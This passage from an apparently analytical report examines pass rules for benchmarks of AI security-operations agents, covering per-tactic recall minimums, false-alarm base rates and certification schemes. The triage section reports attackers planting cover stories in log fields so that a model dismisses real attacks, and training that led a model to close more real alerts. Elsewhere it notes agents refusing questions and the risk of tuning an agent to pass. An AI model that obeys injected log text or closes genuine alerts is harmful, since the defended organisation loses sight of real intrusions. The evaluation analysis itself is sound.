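Many of the runs that Black Hat MEA counted were probably repeated attempts at the same campaigns. Repeated runs are useful because an agent may find a procedure on one attempt and miss it on the next. But they can't show how the agent would handle procedures that aren't in the test.

Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. If an agent attempts each of $n$ procedures $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

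$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from differences in difficulty between procedures, and the second from the agent's inconsistency on the same procedure. Repetition reduces only the second. In Miller's example, where the probabilities of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two attempts at each question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. On those assumptions, three attempts at each of 8 procedures give about the same precision as one attempt at each of 14, and no number of attempts at the same 8 can give more precision than one attempt at each of 24.

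Whether this matters depends on which kind of accuracy is being claimed. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the test's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure benchmark accuracy to any desired precision. A company deciding whether to let an agent run unsupervised needs to know its generalized accuracy, because attackers will not limit themselves to the attacks in Simbian's recordings.

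NIST recommends statistical models that jointly estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model, which often gives narrower intervals. Evaluators should be careful with these methods when the pass rule is a minimum score on each tactic. If the statistical model assumes that an agent's abilities on different tactics are similar, strong results on 12 tactics will raise its estimate for the thirteenth. The strong results would then partly compensate for a weak one, which the rule forbids.

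### A separate demonstration for every tactic

So far, an agent has passed if it scored at least 50% in the test. A stricter evaluator could demand evidence that the agent's true recall is above 50%. The intersection-union test is a simple way to require this for 13 tactics at once.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, explains it with upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property separately, allows each test the same small risk $\alpha$ of passing fabric that falls short on that property, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The overall risk of accepting bad fabric is then also at most $\alpha$. Bad fabric falls short on at least one property, say property $i$, and the buyer can't accept it unless it passes that test:

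$$P(\text{passes all tests}) \le P(\text{passes test } i) \le \alpha$$

The argument works however the properties are related, and the buyer doesn't have to make each test stricter even though there are nine of them.

That is the reverse of the usual problem with multiple tests. When a drug trial can succeed on any one of several outcomes, each extra outcome adds another chance of a false success. According to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), an ineffective drug has about a 22% chance of appearing to work if it is tested on ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% risk of a false success. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a trial that must succeed on every outcome needs no correction for multiple tests, but an effective drug is more likely to fail it.

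Each of the 13 tests must be as strict as if it were the only one, because a bad agent may need to be lucky only once. This happens in Berger's worst case, where a product only just fails one standard and is excellent on the rest. Under the simple rule of 4 out of 8, an agent with a true recall of 50% on every tactic passes only 0.3% of the time, but an agent that is perfect on 12 tactics and just under 50% on one passes 64% of the time. The simple rule therefore reliably rejects agents that are mediocre everywhere but often passes agents with a single blind spot, which are the ones a per-tactic minimum is supposed to catch.

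With $\alpha$ at 5%, Berger's method requires an agent to find 7 of 8 procedures under each tactic, or 59 of 100. The agent with 30% recall on one tactic now passes about once in 800 attempts with 8 procedures per tactic, instead of about once in five. But deserving agents pay for this protection:

| True recall on every tactic | Passes with 8 procedures per tactic | Passes with 100 per tactic |
|---|---|---|
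| 60% | almost never | 0.2% |
| 70% | almost never | 91% |
| 90% | 7% | almost always |
| 95% | 46% | almost always |

A test of Simbian's size would therefore reject most agents that find nine attacks in ten under every tactic. Better statistics can't do much about this. Berger shows that under certain conditions no other reasonable rule passes more good products at the same risk. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) improves on a standard test for some related problems, but it assumes normally distributed measurements, and 8 hit-or-miss results are far from normally distributed.

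An evaluator could instead reject an agent only if the test shows that its recall on some tactic is below 50%. With 8 procedures per tactic, an agent would pass if it found at least 2 under each. The agent with 60% recall on every tactic would pass 89% of the time, but the agent with only 30% recall on one tactic would pass 74% of the time. Zieky and Perie advise examiners to decide which error does more harm and reduce that one, and they give the licensing of airline pilots as a case where wrong passes are clearly worse. Wrong passes also seem worse for security agents that work unsupervised, but they would matter less for an agent whose work an analyst checks.

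### Wrong failures in examinations

Conjunctive rules can fail people who meet the standard. Medical students at Heidelberg have to pass two written exams and a practical one separately. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) used the results of 147 students to model how many truly met the standard. They estimated that 2.3% fell short in at least one part but that 5.3% would fail. About 82% of the unqualified students would fail, but only 36% of all those who failed would be unqualified. Among competent students, 3.5% would fail overall, compared with at most 2% on any single part.

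Most of the failures were wrong largely because so few students were unqualified. A small error rate among the many competent students produced more failures than a high detection rate among the few weak ones. In April 2026, by contrast, few AI agents were qualified. If nearly all agents are far below the threshold, nearly every failure is correct, even on a small test. Wrong failures will become a larger share of all failures as agents improve, so the rule may become less accurate just when customers start to rely on it.

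Zieky and Perie warn that under a conjunctive rule "the least reliable score controls whether a student will pass". Möltner and colleagues found this too simple. In their study, the combined decision was about as accurate, after allowing for chance, as the decision on the best single part. But although each part was a reasonably reliable measure of students in general, none was very accurate at separating students near the pass mark.

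The surgeons' exam is a starker example. All seven senior trainees and two of the six juniors reached the overall pass mark, but only one of the 13 trainees passed all eight operations. At least six of the seven seniors would therefore have failed under a rule that required passing all eight. This small sample is weak evidence about surgeons in general, but it shows that a conjunctive rule can reject nearly everyone the examiners have good reason to consider competent.

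Resits reduce wrong failures but let more unqualified candidates pass. Heidelberg students may retake each part twice. Möltner and colleagues calculated that if students learned nothing between attempts, wrong failures would almost disappear, but more than half of the unqualified students would eventually pass. AI vendors can also retake a test by running an agent again or submitting a slightly different version. The agent with a 30% blind spot has a 19% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 48% chance of passing at least once in three attempts on fresh sets of procedures.

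### What an evaluator should publish

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in AI testing as only beginning to emerge. For a per-tactic minimum, the most important figures to report are the number of procedures under each tactic and the number the agent found, because a percentage alone can't distinguish 2 out of 4 from 50 out of 100. Miller similarly recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions when questions are grouped.

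Each recall also needs an interval that shows which true values are compatible with it. The usual formula for the standard error is unsuitable here. If an agent finds 8 of 8 procedures, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the agent could never miss one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and for grouped questions it proposes a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. When the evaluator counts whole procedures as found or missed, an exact binomial interval is simpler. A hypothetical agent's results might look like this:

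| Tactic | Procedures | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 20 | 16 | 80% | 56–94% |
| Discovery | 12 | 9 | 75% | 43–95% |
| Credential Access | 10 | 6 | 60% | 26–88% |
| Exfiltration | 4 | 2 | 50% | 7–93% |

This agent scores at least 50% on every tactic, so it passes Simbian's rule. But Execution is the only tactic for which the whole interval lies above 50%. The Exfiltration result is compatible with an agent that misses 90% of thefts.

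The evaluator should also state in advance what counts as finding a procedure, how many attempts each vendor may make, and whether an agent must only score 50% or must show statistically that its true recall is above 50%. Publishing the result for every procedure and run would let others recalculate the intervals with campaigns as the unit, or with different thresholds. A tactic with fewer than five procedures should not have a pass mark that requires statistical demonstration at the 5% level, because even a perfect score would not be enough. With four procedures, an agent with a true recall of 50% would find all of them 6% of the time.

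## False alarms, supervision and comparison with existing tools

An agent that flagged every record in a log would meet the minimum score on every tactic, but nobody could pick out the few correct flags from about 100,000 wrong ones.

The pass rule in the Cyber Defense Benchmark doesn't exclude such an agent, and the abstract by Chona and colleagues mentions no penalty for wrong flags. It describes the scoring as "CTF-style", but capture-the-flag contests treat wrong answers differently. On the hacking challenges that Kassianik and colleagues used, an agent had three attempts at each flag, while in their Splunk contest each wrong answer revealed a hint that reduced the score. The Cyber Defense Benchmark also runs as a reinforcement-learning environment, and its reward could include a deduction for wrong flags, but a pass rule based on recall would still ignore that deduction.

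No model came close to passing in April 2026, so none could have benefited from this gap. The gap would matter if a developer tuned an agent to pass.

The rule's phrase "unsupervised SOC deployment" also doesn't specify the agent's job, including what the agent may do without approval and who checks its work. An agent can be fit for one job but not another, and the consequences of false alarms differ between jobs.

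### Ninety real alerts among ten thousand

Suppose a company logs 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. An agent has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. It finds 90 malicious events and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is 90 out of 10,090, or 0.9%. If analysts spent five minutes on each alert, a day's alerts would take 841 hours, or about 105 eight-hour shifts.

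With recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $b$ of malicious events in the log,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Improving recall would barely help, because even if the agent found all 100 malicious events, its precision would rise only to 1%. For half of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag at most about one in every 111,000 harmless events.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 1999 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. In Axelsson's example, 20 of a million records a day came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

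The problem may not show up in a test where malicious examples are much more common than in real life. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tests how well models spot vulnerable code, using samples about half of which are vulnerable. On a test with that balance, the agent in the example would have a precision of 99.9%. On a log like Simbian's, with 159 malicious events in 100,000, it would have 59%. On the example company's own log it has 0.9%, although the agent is equally good in all three cases. So publishing precision would not be enough. AWS reports the false-alarm rate, which a customer can combine with the number of events in its own logs to estimate how many false alarms it would get.

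The formula overestimates false alarms for some agents, because it assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same however large the log is. That is roughly true of a rule that checks every event separately, but an agent that follows leads from one event to the next never looks at most of the log. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events in one of their simulated companies, the share of reported indicators that belonged to the attack fell only from 69% to 65%. If the number of wrong indicators had also tripled, the share would have fallen to about 43%. But their agents always started from an alert about a real attack. In a SOC, most alerts may be false, so an agent also has to recognise when there is nothing to find.

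### Recall within an alert budget

A score can account for false alarms by capping them at the number analysts can handle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) ranks each tool's alerts from most to least suspicious and counts the attacks the tool finds before it exceeds ten false alarms a day. The tests used a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 employees, 415,040 events a day and 26 types of attack.

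| Detection method | False alarms a day at its own setting | Attacks found at that setting | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Tuned correlation rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned fusion | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Signatures compare each event with 29 known bad patterns, much as Sigma rules do. Behaviour baselines flag whatever is unusual for a person or device. Correlation rules also use background information, such as who is on call, and tuning switches off the ones that keep firing on normal activity. Fusion adds up weak signals about the same person or machine and gives less weight to rules that fire often. Graph fusion also passes some of the suspicion to anything linked to that person or machine.

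All five methods find more than half of the attacks at their own settings, and signatures find the most. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, signatures find no attacks, and with a limit of 100 they find only 1%. A buyer who looked only at recall would therefore choose signatures, which are the worst method for a small team.

These are best cases, as Canale acknowledges, because the simulated company logs everything and keeps complete records of who owns what. On 58 days of real login records from the public LANL dataset, the same methods found the testers' intrusions within the budget only once. Recall within the budget also halved when the simulated company became ten times as large.

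Tuning rules to reduce false alarms can also make them miss attacks they previously caught. The tuned rules lost two-thirds of their recall on the ten of 26 attack types that were left out of the tuning. A team that sets a strict limit on alerts therefore has more reason to check recall by tactic, since it may have switched off the rules that covered a particular tactic.

### Sorting alerts for an analyst

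In the least ambitious of three common jobs, the agent decides which alerts from other tools an analyst should see. It can't detect attacks that those tools missed. It can save time, but it can also dismiss real attacks that the company's tools had already detected.

Canale measured both effects. A language model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the people and machines involved. If the model called the alert benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert was closed. This removed 90% of the false alarms the model saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks. In the example with 10,090 alerts, those rates would leave about 1,000 false alarms and between 50 and 62 real alerts. Eleven analysts could then handle the workload instead of 105, but they would never see the real alerts that the model had closed.

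Attackers can make this worse by writing cover stories into log fields they control, which led the model to dismiss more attacks. Training can also make it worse. In all six attempts, reinforcement learning led a small model to close more of the alerts about real attacks of unfamiliar types, from 36% before training to 43–86% after.

Canale got much better results by limiting what the model could close. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if its confidence was at least 0.9. With Gemini 4 in this role, the whole system kept 61% of the attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. Four-fifths of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model erased none of the other 25. In three new simulations, the system kept 57% of the attacks and the model erased four. The system detected only 17% of attacks of the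 types left out of the tuning, so the limits made the model safer but didn't help the rest of the system detect unfamiliar attacks.

The SOC needs to know what share of real alerts the agent wrongly closes, and a breakdown by tactic would be useful. Recall over raw log events is the wrong measure because the agent receives only alerts. If the agent closes most of the real alerts about Collection, the SOC can send all Collection alerts directly to an analyst and still save time on the rest. The SOC therefore doesn't need to reject an agent for handling one tactic badly, as long as it knows about the weakness.

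When there are more alerts than analysts can read, an agent that only reorders them may be no safer than one that closes some, because the alerts it ranks lowest go unread.

### Hunting with a person approving actions

In a more demanding job, the agent searches the logs itself and proposes actions, such as blocking an address or disabling an account, which an analyst approves or rejects. This review reduces the harm from false alarms but does nothing about attacks the agent misses, since those attacks prompt no proposal.

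An analyst reviewing the agents' proposals would have many wrong ones to catch. The agents that Amouyal and colleagues tested had an indicator precision of only 61–72%. On the simplest attacks, which lasted minutes, they reached every expected conclusion, but more than 40% of their indicators were wrong. If the analyst approved blocking everything in such a report, some of the blocks would affect ordinary customers or suppliers.

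Checking an agent's answers also takes analysts' time. Kassianik and colleagues put the cost of Claude Opus 4.8's Splunk run at $28.80, not counting that time. An analyst paid $60 an hour would cost as much after 29 minutes, which is less than one minute for each of the 31 questions. An agent with slightly lower recall but much higher precision could easily be cheaper to use.

If the SOC's own hunters and tools still cover a tactic such as Exfiltration, an agent that can't detect it is an incomplete but useful addition. If the analysts stop hunting because they now have an agent, the company can't detect that tactic either. In that case, a minimum on recall makes sense even though a person approves every action.

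### Acting alone

When the agent carries out its own decisions, a false alarm interrupts someone's work, as happened when three products blocked harmless activity in MITRE's 2025 tests. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a benchmark in which software defends a simulated network and can restore machines it believes to be compromised. Only 45.6% of one defender's restorations were correct, according to the simulator's record of where the attacker was. The benchmark's evaluator doesn't save that record, so readers can't learn from its score how often a defender restored a healthy machine.

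On a real network, a healthy machine that the agent shuts down by mistake may be in use, or it may run the payroll. An attacker who knew how the agent reacts could provoke it into shutting down something important. The Cyber Defense Benchmark doesn't test for any of this, because its agents report times and take no action. Passing it would show at most that an agent can find attacks without help, not that it can respond to them safely.

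A refusal to answer is also more serious when nobody is on duty, because it can mean a missed attack rather than a nuisance for the analyst. Kassianik and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of its 93 attempts at the Splunk questions, and Opus 4.8 in 2 of 93.

Failure to detect one tactic can disqualify an agent from this job, but only if nothing else would catch the attacker in time. Many companies would keep their EDR product running alongside the agent. They could also let the agent act alone in some situations, such as cutting off an infected laptop at night, and require approval for actions on servers. Such restrictions limit the damage from false alarms, but the company still needs another tool or a person to catch tactics the agent can't detect.

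### Would existing products or analysts pass?

A 50% minimum on every tactic would be a strange requirement if no tool in use today could meet it. Results from MITRE's product tests can partly show whether any tool does, even without a breakdown by tactic, because if every action has one tactic, a product's lowest recall on any tactic can't be higher than its overall recall.

CrowdStrike's product raised an alarm on 37% of the actions in the Carbanak and FIN7 round, so its lowest tactic can't have been above 37%. In 2024 two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack, so they would have failed the 50% minimum. In 2025 Sophos reported a detection for all 90 actions in its repeat run, which is 100% on every tactic in the test. A good product can therefore score at least 50% on every tactic in one year's test when most products would have failed the previous year's, and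 the difference reflects the tests as much as the products.

Companies can also run simulated attacks on their own networks. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) summarises more than 338 million simulations. As a vendor, Picus has a commercial interest in showing that defences have gaps. An overall rate of 37% means that, taken together, the defences in its data block less than half of the actions under at least one tactic. But blocking is a much stricter standard than detection. A company's staff couldn't work if it blocked every attempt to list a directory, so a good defence will let many of these actions through and record them. The 37% therefore can't be compared directly with an AI agent's recall, and it doesn't show that current products would fail a detection test.

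Figures from deployed agents would be more useful, but recall is hard to measure in normal operation because nobody knows how many attacks went undetected. Simbian's 95% accuracy figure is not a substitute for recall. A company could get a better estimate of recall by running harmless simulated attacks while the agent is in use and counting how many it reports.

Human analysts are the most obvious comparison, but Chona and colleagues give no score for them in their abstract. A real intern's score on the same logs would be more informative than Black Hat MEA's comparison of the best model to "a bright intern with a short attention span". Experienced threat hunters might also do badly on the share of events found, because they report attacks rather than individual log records.

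A fair comparison would also account for the limited time people have to review alerts. In Canale's simulation, a team that relied on signatures and could tolerate 100 false alarms a day would find 1% of the attacks, although the signatures had flagged 73% of them. An agent with 40% recall and few false alarms would be a large improvement for that team, even though it would fail a 50% minimum. If nobody would otherwise search the logs, the agent only has to be better than no search.

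A buyer could also compare the agent with a fixed script, which is cheaper than using a human team. Amouyal and colleagues included a comparison of this kind, running a fixed sequence of searches from experts' playbooks and using a language model only to write up the results. An agent that chooses its own steps should find more than the script does or make fewer mistakes.

### What the agent adds

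A company that keeps its existing tools should care more about how many attacks an agent detects that the tools miss than about how many it detects in total. Suppose the tools detect 72 of 100 attack procedures, and the company is choosing between two agents. To be cautious, it assumes that each agent's detections overlap with the tools' as much as possible.

| | Procedures | Tools find | Agent C finds | C adds | Agent D finds | D adds |
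|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 40 | 38 | 28 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Discovery | 30 | 24 | 21 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Collection | 20 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Exfiltration | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| **Total** | 100 | 72 | 64 | 5 | 31 | 14 |

Agent C finds twice as many procedures as Agent D and at least 50% of those under every tactic. Agent D finds only 10% under Execution and Discovery, far below the per-tactic minimum. But Agent D raises the company's total from 72 to 86, while Agent C raises it only to 77, because the company's existing tools were already good at finding the procedures that Agent D misses.

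The minimum gives a more sensible result if the company applies it to the whole defence. The tools alone fail, with 30% on Collection and 40% on Exfiltration. Adding C brings both to exactly 50%, and adding D brings both to 80%.

Similarly, the detectors in Canale's simulation missed data thefts that showed up only as an unusual volume in a single log. Canale then added a baseline for each user, database table and hour, which caught 29 of 39. This baseline alone would score close to zero on most tactics, but it caught thefts that much better detectors had missed. Low-scoring detectors don't always help, though. One machine-learning method in the same work ranked attacks worse than a simple count of each machine's or person's connections, and it improved the combined results on only one dataset.

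To measure what an agent adds, an evaluator has to run the company's existing tools on the same logs and compare the two lists of detections. A public benchmark can't do this for every customer, but it could publish which procedures each agent found, so customers could compare them with what their own tools catch. The comparison should also count the agent's extra false alarms, because they take up time that analysts would have spent on the existing tools' alerts.

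All this assumes that the company keeps its tools and analysts. If it switched off the tools and relied on the agent alone, it would detect 64 procedures with C and 31 with D.

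## Pass rules that combine minimums with a total score

A per-tactic minimum can reject an agent that a company might sensibly buy because its existing tools cover the tactic where the agent is weak. If evaluators use only a total score, an agent with a serious gap can pass. They can use both. Certification schemes elsewhere in security combine total scores, minimums and deadlines, and parts of those schemes could be used for AI agents.

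### A total without minimums

AV-TEST's *Certified Security* describes how the German laboratory certifies antivirus products. A Windows product can earn up to 6 points each for protection against malware, performance (how little it slows the computer) and usability (mainly how few false alarms it raises), and it needs 10 of the 18 points to get the seal. The published rule sets no minimum in any category, so a product with 6 points for performance, 4 for usability and none for protection would qualify.

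Such a product is unlikely to turn up. In AV-TEST (2025), even products from K7 Computing and Point Wild, which earned the seal but not the higher "Top Product" label, scored 16.5 points. Virus Bulletin's *First AV-Test certifications of 2011 published* (2011) reports that 5 of 22 products fell short of an earlier pass mark of 11 points, when the tests also covered cleaning up infections.

Vendors now have more reason to aim for the Top Product label, which takes 17.5 points. That total has a minimum built into it, because a product that loses at most half a point overall must have at least 5.5 in every category. In general, if the weighted average of a product's scores is at least $c$, its score in a category with weight $w_t$ is at least

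$$r_t \ge 1 - \frac{1 - c}{w_t}$$

A high enough total can therefore replace a minimum, but for detection it would have to be very high. Exfiltration made up 5% of the events in the two-agent example, so only a pooled recall of at least 97.5% would guarantee 50% recall on that tactic. With 13 equally weighted tactics, the average across tactics would have to be about 96% to guarantee the same minimum.

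AV-TEST does set minimums for smart-home devices, in communication, data protection and application security. The difference is reasonable because a buyer may accept a slower computer in return for better protection, but a camera that encrypts its traffic well and stores the footage carelessly still exposes its owner.

### Gaps that can and cannot wait

The US defence department's CMMC scheme sets security requirements for its contractors, 110 of them at Level 2. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, part of a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it doesn't meet:

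| Likely effect of the gap | Points lost | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of protected data | 5 | 42 |
| A specific and confined effect | 3 | 14 |
| A limited or indirect effect | 1 | 51 |
| Depends on how much is in place | 3 or 5 | 2 |

The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because assessors can't complete the assessment without one. The two requirements with partial credit are multi-factor authentication and encryption. A contractor that meets none of the scored requirements would get −203 points.

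A contractor with gaps can still get "conditional" status and, according to the Federal Register notice on the contracting rules, win contracts with that status for up to 180 days. CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a reprint of the regulation, lists the conditions. The contractor must score at least 88 points, which is 80% of the maximum. No gap may be worth more than 1 point, except encryption that is in use but lacks official validation. Six named requirements, such as escorting visitors and keeping physical access logs, must already be in place.

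This is much less compensatory than most points systems. A contractor that misses one five-point requirement scores 105, or 95%, and gets no status. Another with 22 one-point gaps scores 88 and qualifies if all 22 are on the permitted list. The total only limits the number of minor gaps. Hive Systems' *POA&M Pitfalls* counts 47 requirements that a contractor may leave for later, which matches the lists in the regulations.

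Five of the six named requirements are worth only one point each, so contractors could have postponed them under the weights alone. The department evidently insisted on them for some reason other than the likely harm of leaving them unmet.

The rule pushes contractors to close serious gaps first, and the deadline stops them from leaving the others open indefinitely. An official told Inside Cybersecurity that about 75% of the companies assessed had failed to meet the requirements and had taken "way too long" to close the gaps. A loophole remains, because a temporary deficiency counts as met if the contractor has a suitable plan for correcting it and can show progress.

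Strict minimums work better for contractors than they would for AI agents, because a contractor controls whether it escorts visitors and an assessor can check that it does. An agent's recall on Collection is estimated from a handful of attacks, so a strict minimum would pass some agents that should fail and fail some that should pass.

### The weakest area

FIPS 140-3 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes 11 areas, each with four security levels, and notes that a module's level in one area can differ from its overall level. Under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, a module's overall level was its lowest level in any area, so a module with level 3 in ten areas and level 1 in the eleventh was level 1 overall.

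This works like a per-tactic minimum with four grades. It makes sense for cryptographic modules because an attacker who gets hold of one can choose which area to attack, and a tamper-proof case doesn't help if anyone can log in as administrator. But most intruders have to get through several tactics in a row, and a detection under any of them can expose the attack.

The requirements for a level also differ from area to area. According to atsec (2019), a testing company, the requirements for specifying a module stay the same from level 1 to level 4, while those for its interfaces become stricter. NIST's *An overview of the number of Security Requirements* lists 45 test requirements for a hardware module's roles and authentication at level 1 and 71 at level 4, but 49 for its specification at every level. Experts wrote separate requirements for each area instead of applying one percentage to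 all of them. An evaluator of AI agents could similarly write separate requirements for each tactic. For Exfiltration, level 1 might require finding a bulk upload to an unfamiliar server, and level 2 finding a slow theft hidden in ordinary web traffic.

Under a weakest-area rule, a vendor can raise a product's overall level only by improving its worst area, and some products can't improve enough to reach the higher levels. NIST's *FIPS 140-3, Revised DRAFT Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009) would have limited software modules to level 2 overall, however well they did in other areas. A similar cap might be appropriate for an agent that reads only Windows logs.

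### Credit for stopping an attack early

*Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025), from the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, scores whole attacks. The test ran 50 attacks against each of 12 products, in three phases, each a group of ATT&CK tactics. Phase 1 is getting into a computer and staying there (Initial Access, Execution and Persistence). Phase 2 is spreading through the network, and includes Discovery and Credential Access. Phase 3 is the theft or damage. An attack moves to the next phase only if the product fails to block it.

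The laboratory records the share of attacks that the product has blocked by the end of each phase ($A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$) and the share that it has reported ($P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$). The score is the average of all six:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A_1 + A_2 + A_3}{3} + \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_3}{3}\right)$$

A product needs 92% to be certified. Four of the results:

| Product | Blocked in phase 1 | Blocked by the end of phase 2 | Blocked by the end of phase 3 | Score |
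|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| G Data | 86% | 100% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Vendor B | 80% | 94% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Vendor A | 74% | 94% | 100% | 89.7% |

All 12 products eventually blocked all 50 attacks, yet two failed because they were too slow. Vendor B let three attacks reach phase 3. If it had stopped and reported those three in phase 2, its score would have been above 93%. (The phase results for Vendor B actually average 91.3%, not the published 91.7%, but it fails either way.)

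Besides the score, AV-Comparatives applies two other rules. It stops testing a product after five attacks that the product neither blocks nor reports, and it refuses certification if the estimated cost of using the product, including false alarms, is too high. ESET's product beat Check Point's in phase 1, but false alarms helped raise its estimated five-year cost to $2,132 per computer, against $1,620 for Check Point. Without this penalty, vendors would have an incentive to block anything unusual. Even with it, CrowdStrike entered with its settings on "Extra Aggressive". The penalty is based on a rough 2015 estimate of what bad alerts cost a company, adjusted for inflation.

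The certification sets no minimum score for any tactic, and its design would make one hard to apply, because a product that blocks an attack in phase 1 is never tested on detecting the theft. All ten certified products had blocked every attack by the end of phase 2, so their results don't cover Collection or Exfiltration. A company worried about employees who steal files with their own logins would learn little from the certificate.

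AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed the laboratory's next round. DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), an automatically generated summary, says the threshold was again 92% and the 11 earned the highest certification, "Certified Leader". Bitdefender (2026) advertised that label together with "100% Prevention". Vendors that failed in 2025 could stay anonymous, which made entering less risky but kept buyers from learning which products to avoid.

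SE Labs' PIVOT test also groups products by outcome, separating those that stop an attack from those that only detect it. A vendor can't do well just by raising an alert for every technique, as it might in a test that counts detections. SE Labs planned to finish testing in October. According to Poireault, analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence, and vendors will learn about their products' gaps, before the results come out in January 2027. If SE Labs sets a pass mark, it will have to decide how much credit to give a product that detects an attack but doesn't stop it.

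### Totals weighted by frequency or harm

For AI agents, the simplest change would be to weight the tactics deliberately instead of letting the number of log records do it. With a weight $w_t$ for each tactic, the score is

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_t w_t r_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Agent A had 90% recall on Execution and Discovery, 40% on Credential Access and 0% on Exfiltration, while Agent B had 55–60% on all four. The tactics could be weighted by the shares of attacker groups and malware that Rahman and Williams found using each one. They could also be weighted by harm, using CMMC's 5, 3 and 1 points, with 5 for Exfiltration, 3 for Credential Access and 1 each for Execution and Discovery. A third option is to multiply each tactic's two weights.

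| Basis of the weights | Execution | Discovery | Credential Access | Exfiltration | A's score | B's score | Passes at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 76 | 75 | 28 | 25 | 72% | 56% | Both |
| Harm done | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 30% | 58% | B |
| Frequency × harm done | 76 | 75 | 84 | 125 | 47% | 57% | B |
| The same, with 4 points for Exfiltration | 76 | 75 | 84 | 100 | 51% | 57% | Both |
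| Harm prevented | 100 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 68% | 56% | Both |

Agent A fails if Exfiltration is given 5 points for harm and passes if it is given 4. Nobody can estimate harm precisely enough to choose between those values, and a vendor whose product is near the threshold will argue for whichever value helps it pass.

The last row uses AV-Comparatives' estimates of how much of a breach's cost a company avoids by blocking the attack in each phase: all of it in phase 1, 75% in phase 2 and 25% in phase 3. Most of the harm happens at the end of an attack, but a defender prevents most of it by acting at the beginning. So "weighted by harm" could mean giving Exfiltration the highest weight, which gives Agent A a score of 30%, or the lowest, which gives it 68%. The second reading is better for an agent meant to stop attacks, though it assumes that the agent can see the attacker go through the early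 phases.

Weights based on how often tactics appear in public reports may be too low for the tactics that are hardest to detect, because the reports leave out what investigators couldn't see. Attackers can also use any published set of weights to learn which tactics vendors have the least reason to work on.

### Minimums on selected tactics

An evaluator could require a minimum total score and add per-tactic minimums only where one weak tactic can let an attack through. Suppose the rule requires at least 50% pooled recall and at least 50% recall on Credential Access. Agent B passes. Agent A has 78% pooled recall but fails because it found only 12 of 30 Credential Access events. It would pass if it found three more, even if it still missed every data theft. If the minimum applied to Exfiltration instead, A would need to find five of the ten Exfiltration events.

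Setting minimums on fewer tactics also reduces failures due to chance. With 8 attack procedures per tactic, an agent with a true recall of 60% on every tactic has a 56% chance of meeting a 50% minimum on three tactics, compared with 8% on all 13.

CMMC's conditional status is also worth borrowing. An agent that falls short on a less critical tactic could start work if an analyst or another tool covers that tactic, and the vendor would have to show an improvement by a set date. For Agent A, the company might have its staff handle suspected data theft for six months, but they would need another way to detect it, since A won't flag it.

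But the choice of tactics can decide which agent wins. Both agents meet a minimum on Execution and Discovery, while only B meets one on Credential Access or Exfiltration. An evaluator who sells a competing product could pick the tactics on which that product does well and easily justify the choice afterwards. Vendors would also concentrate on the selected tactics and might neglect the rest. The evaluator can reduce the risk of a biased choice by publishing the list and the reasons before any agent runs, but that gives vendors longer to prepare for the selected tactics.

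### Detection before a deadline

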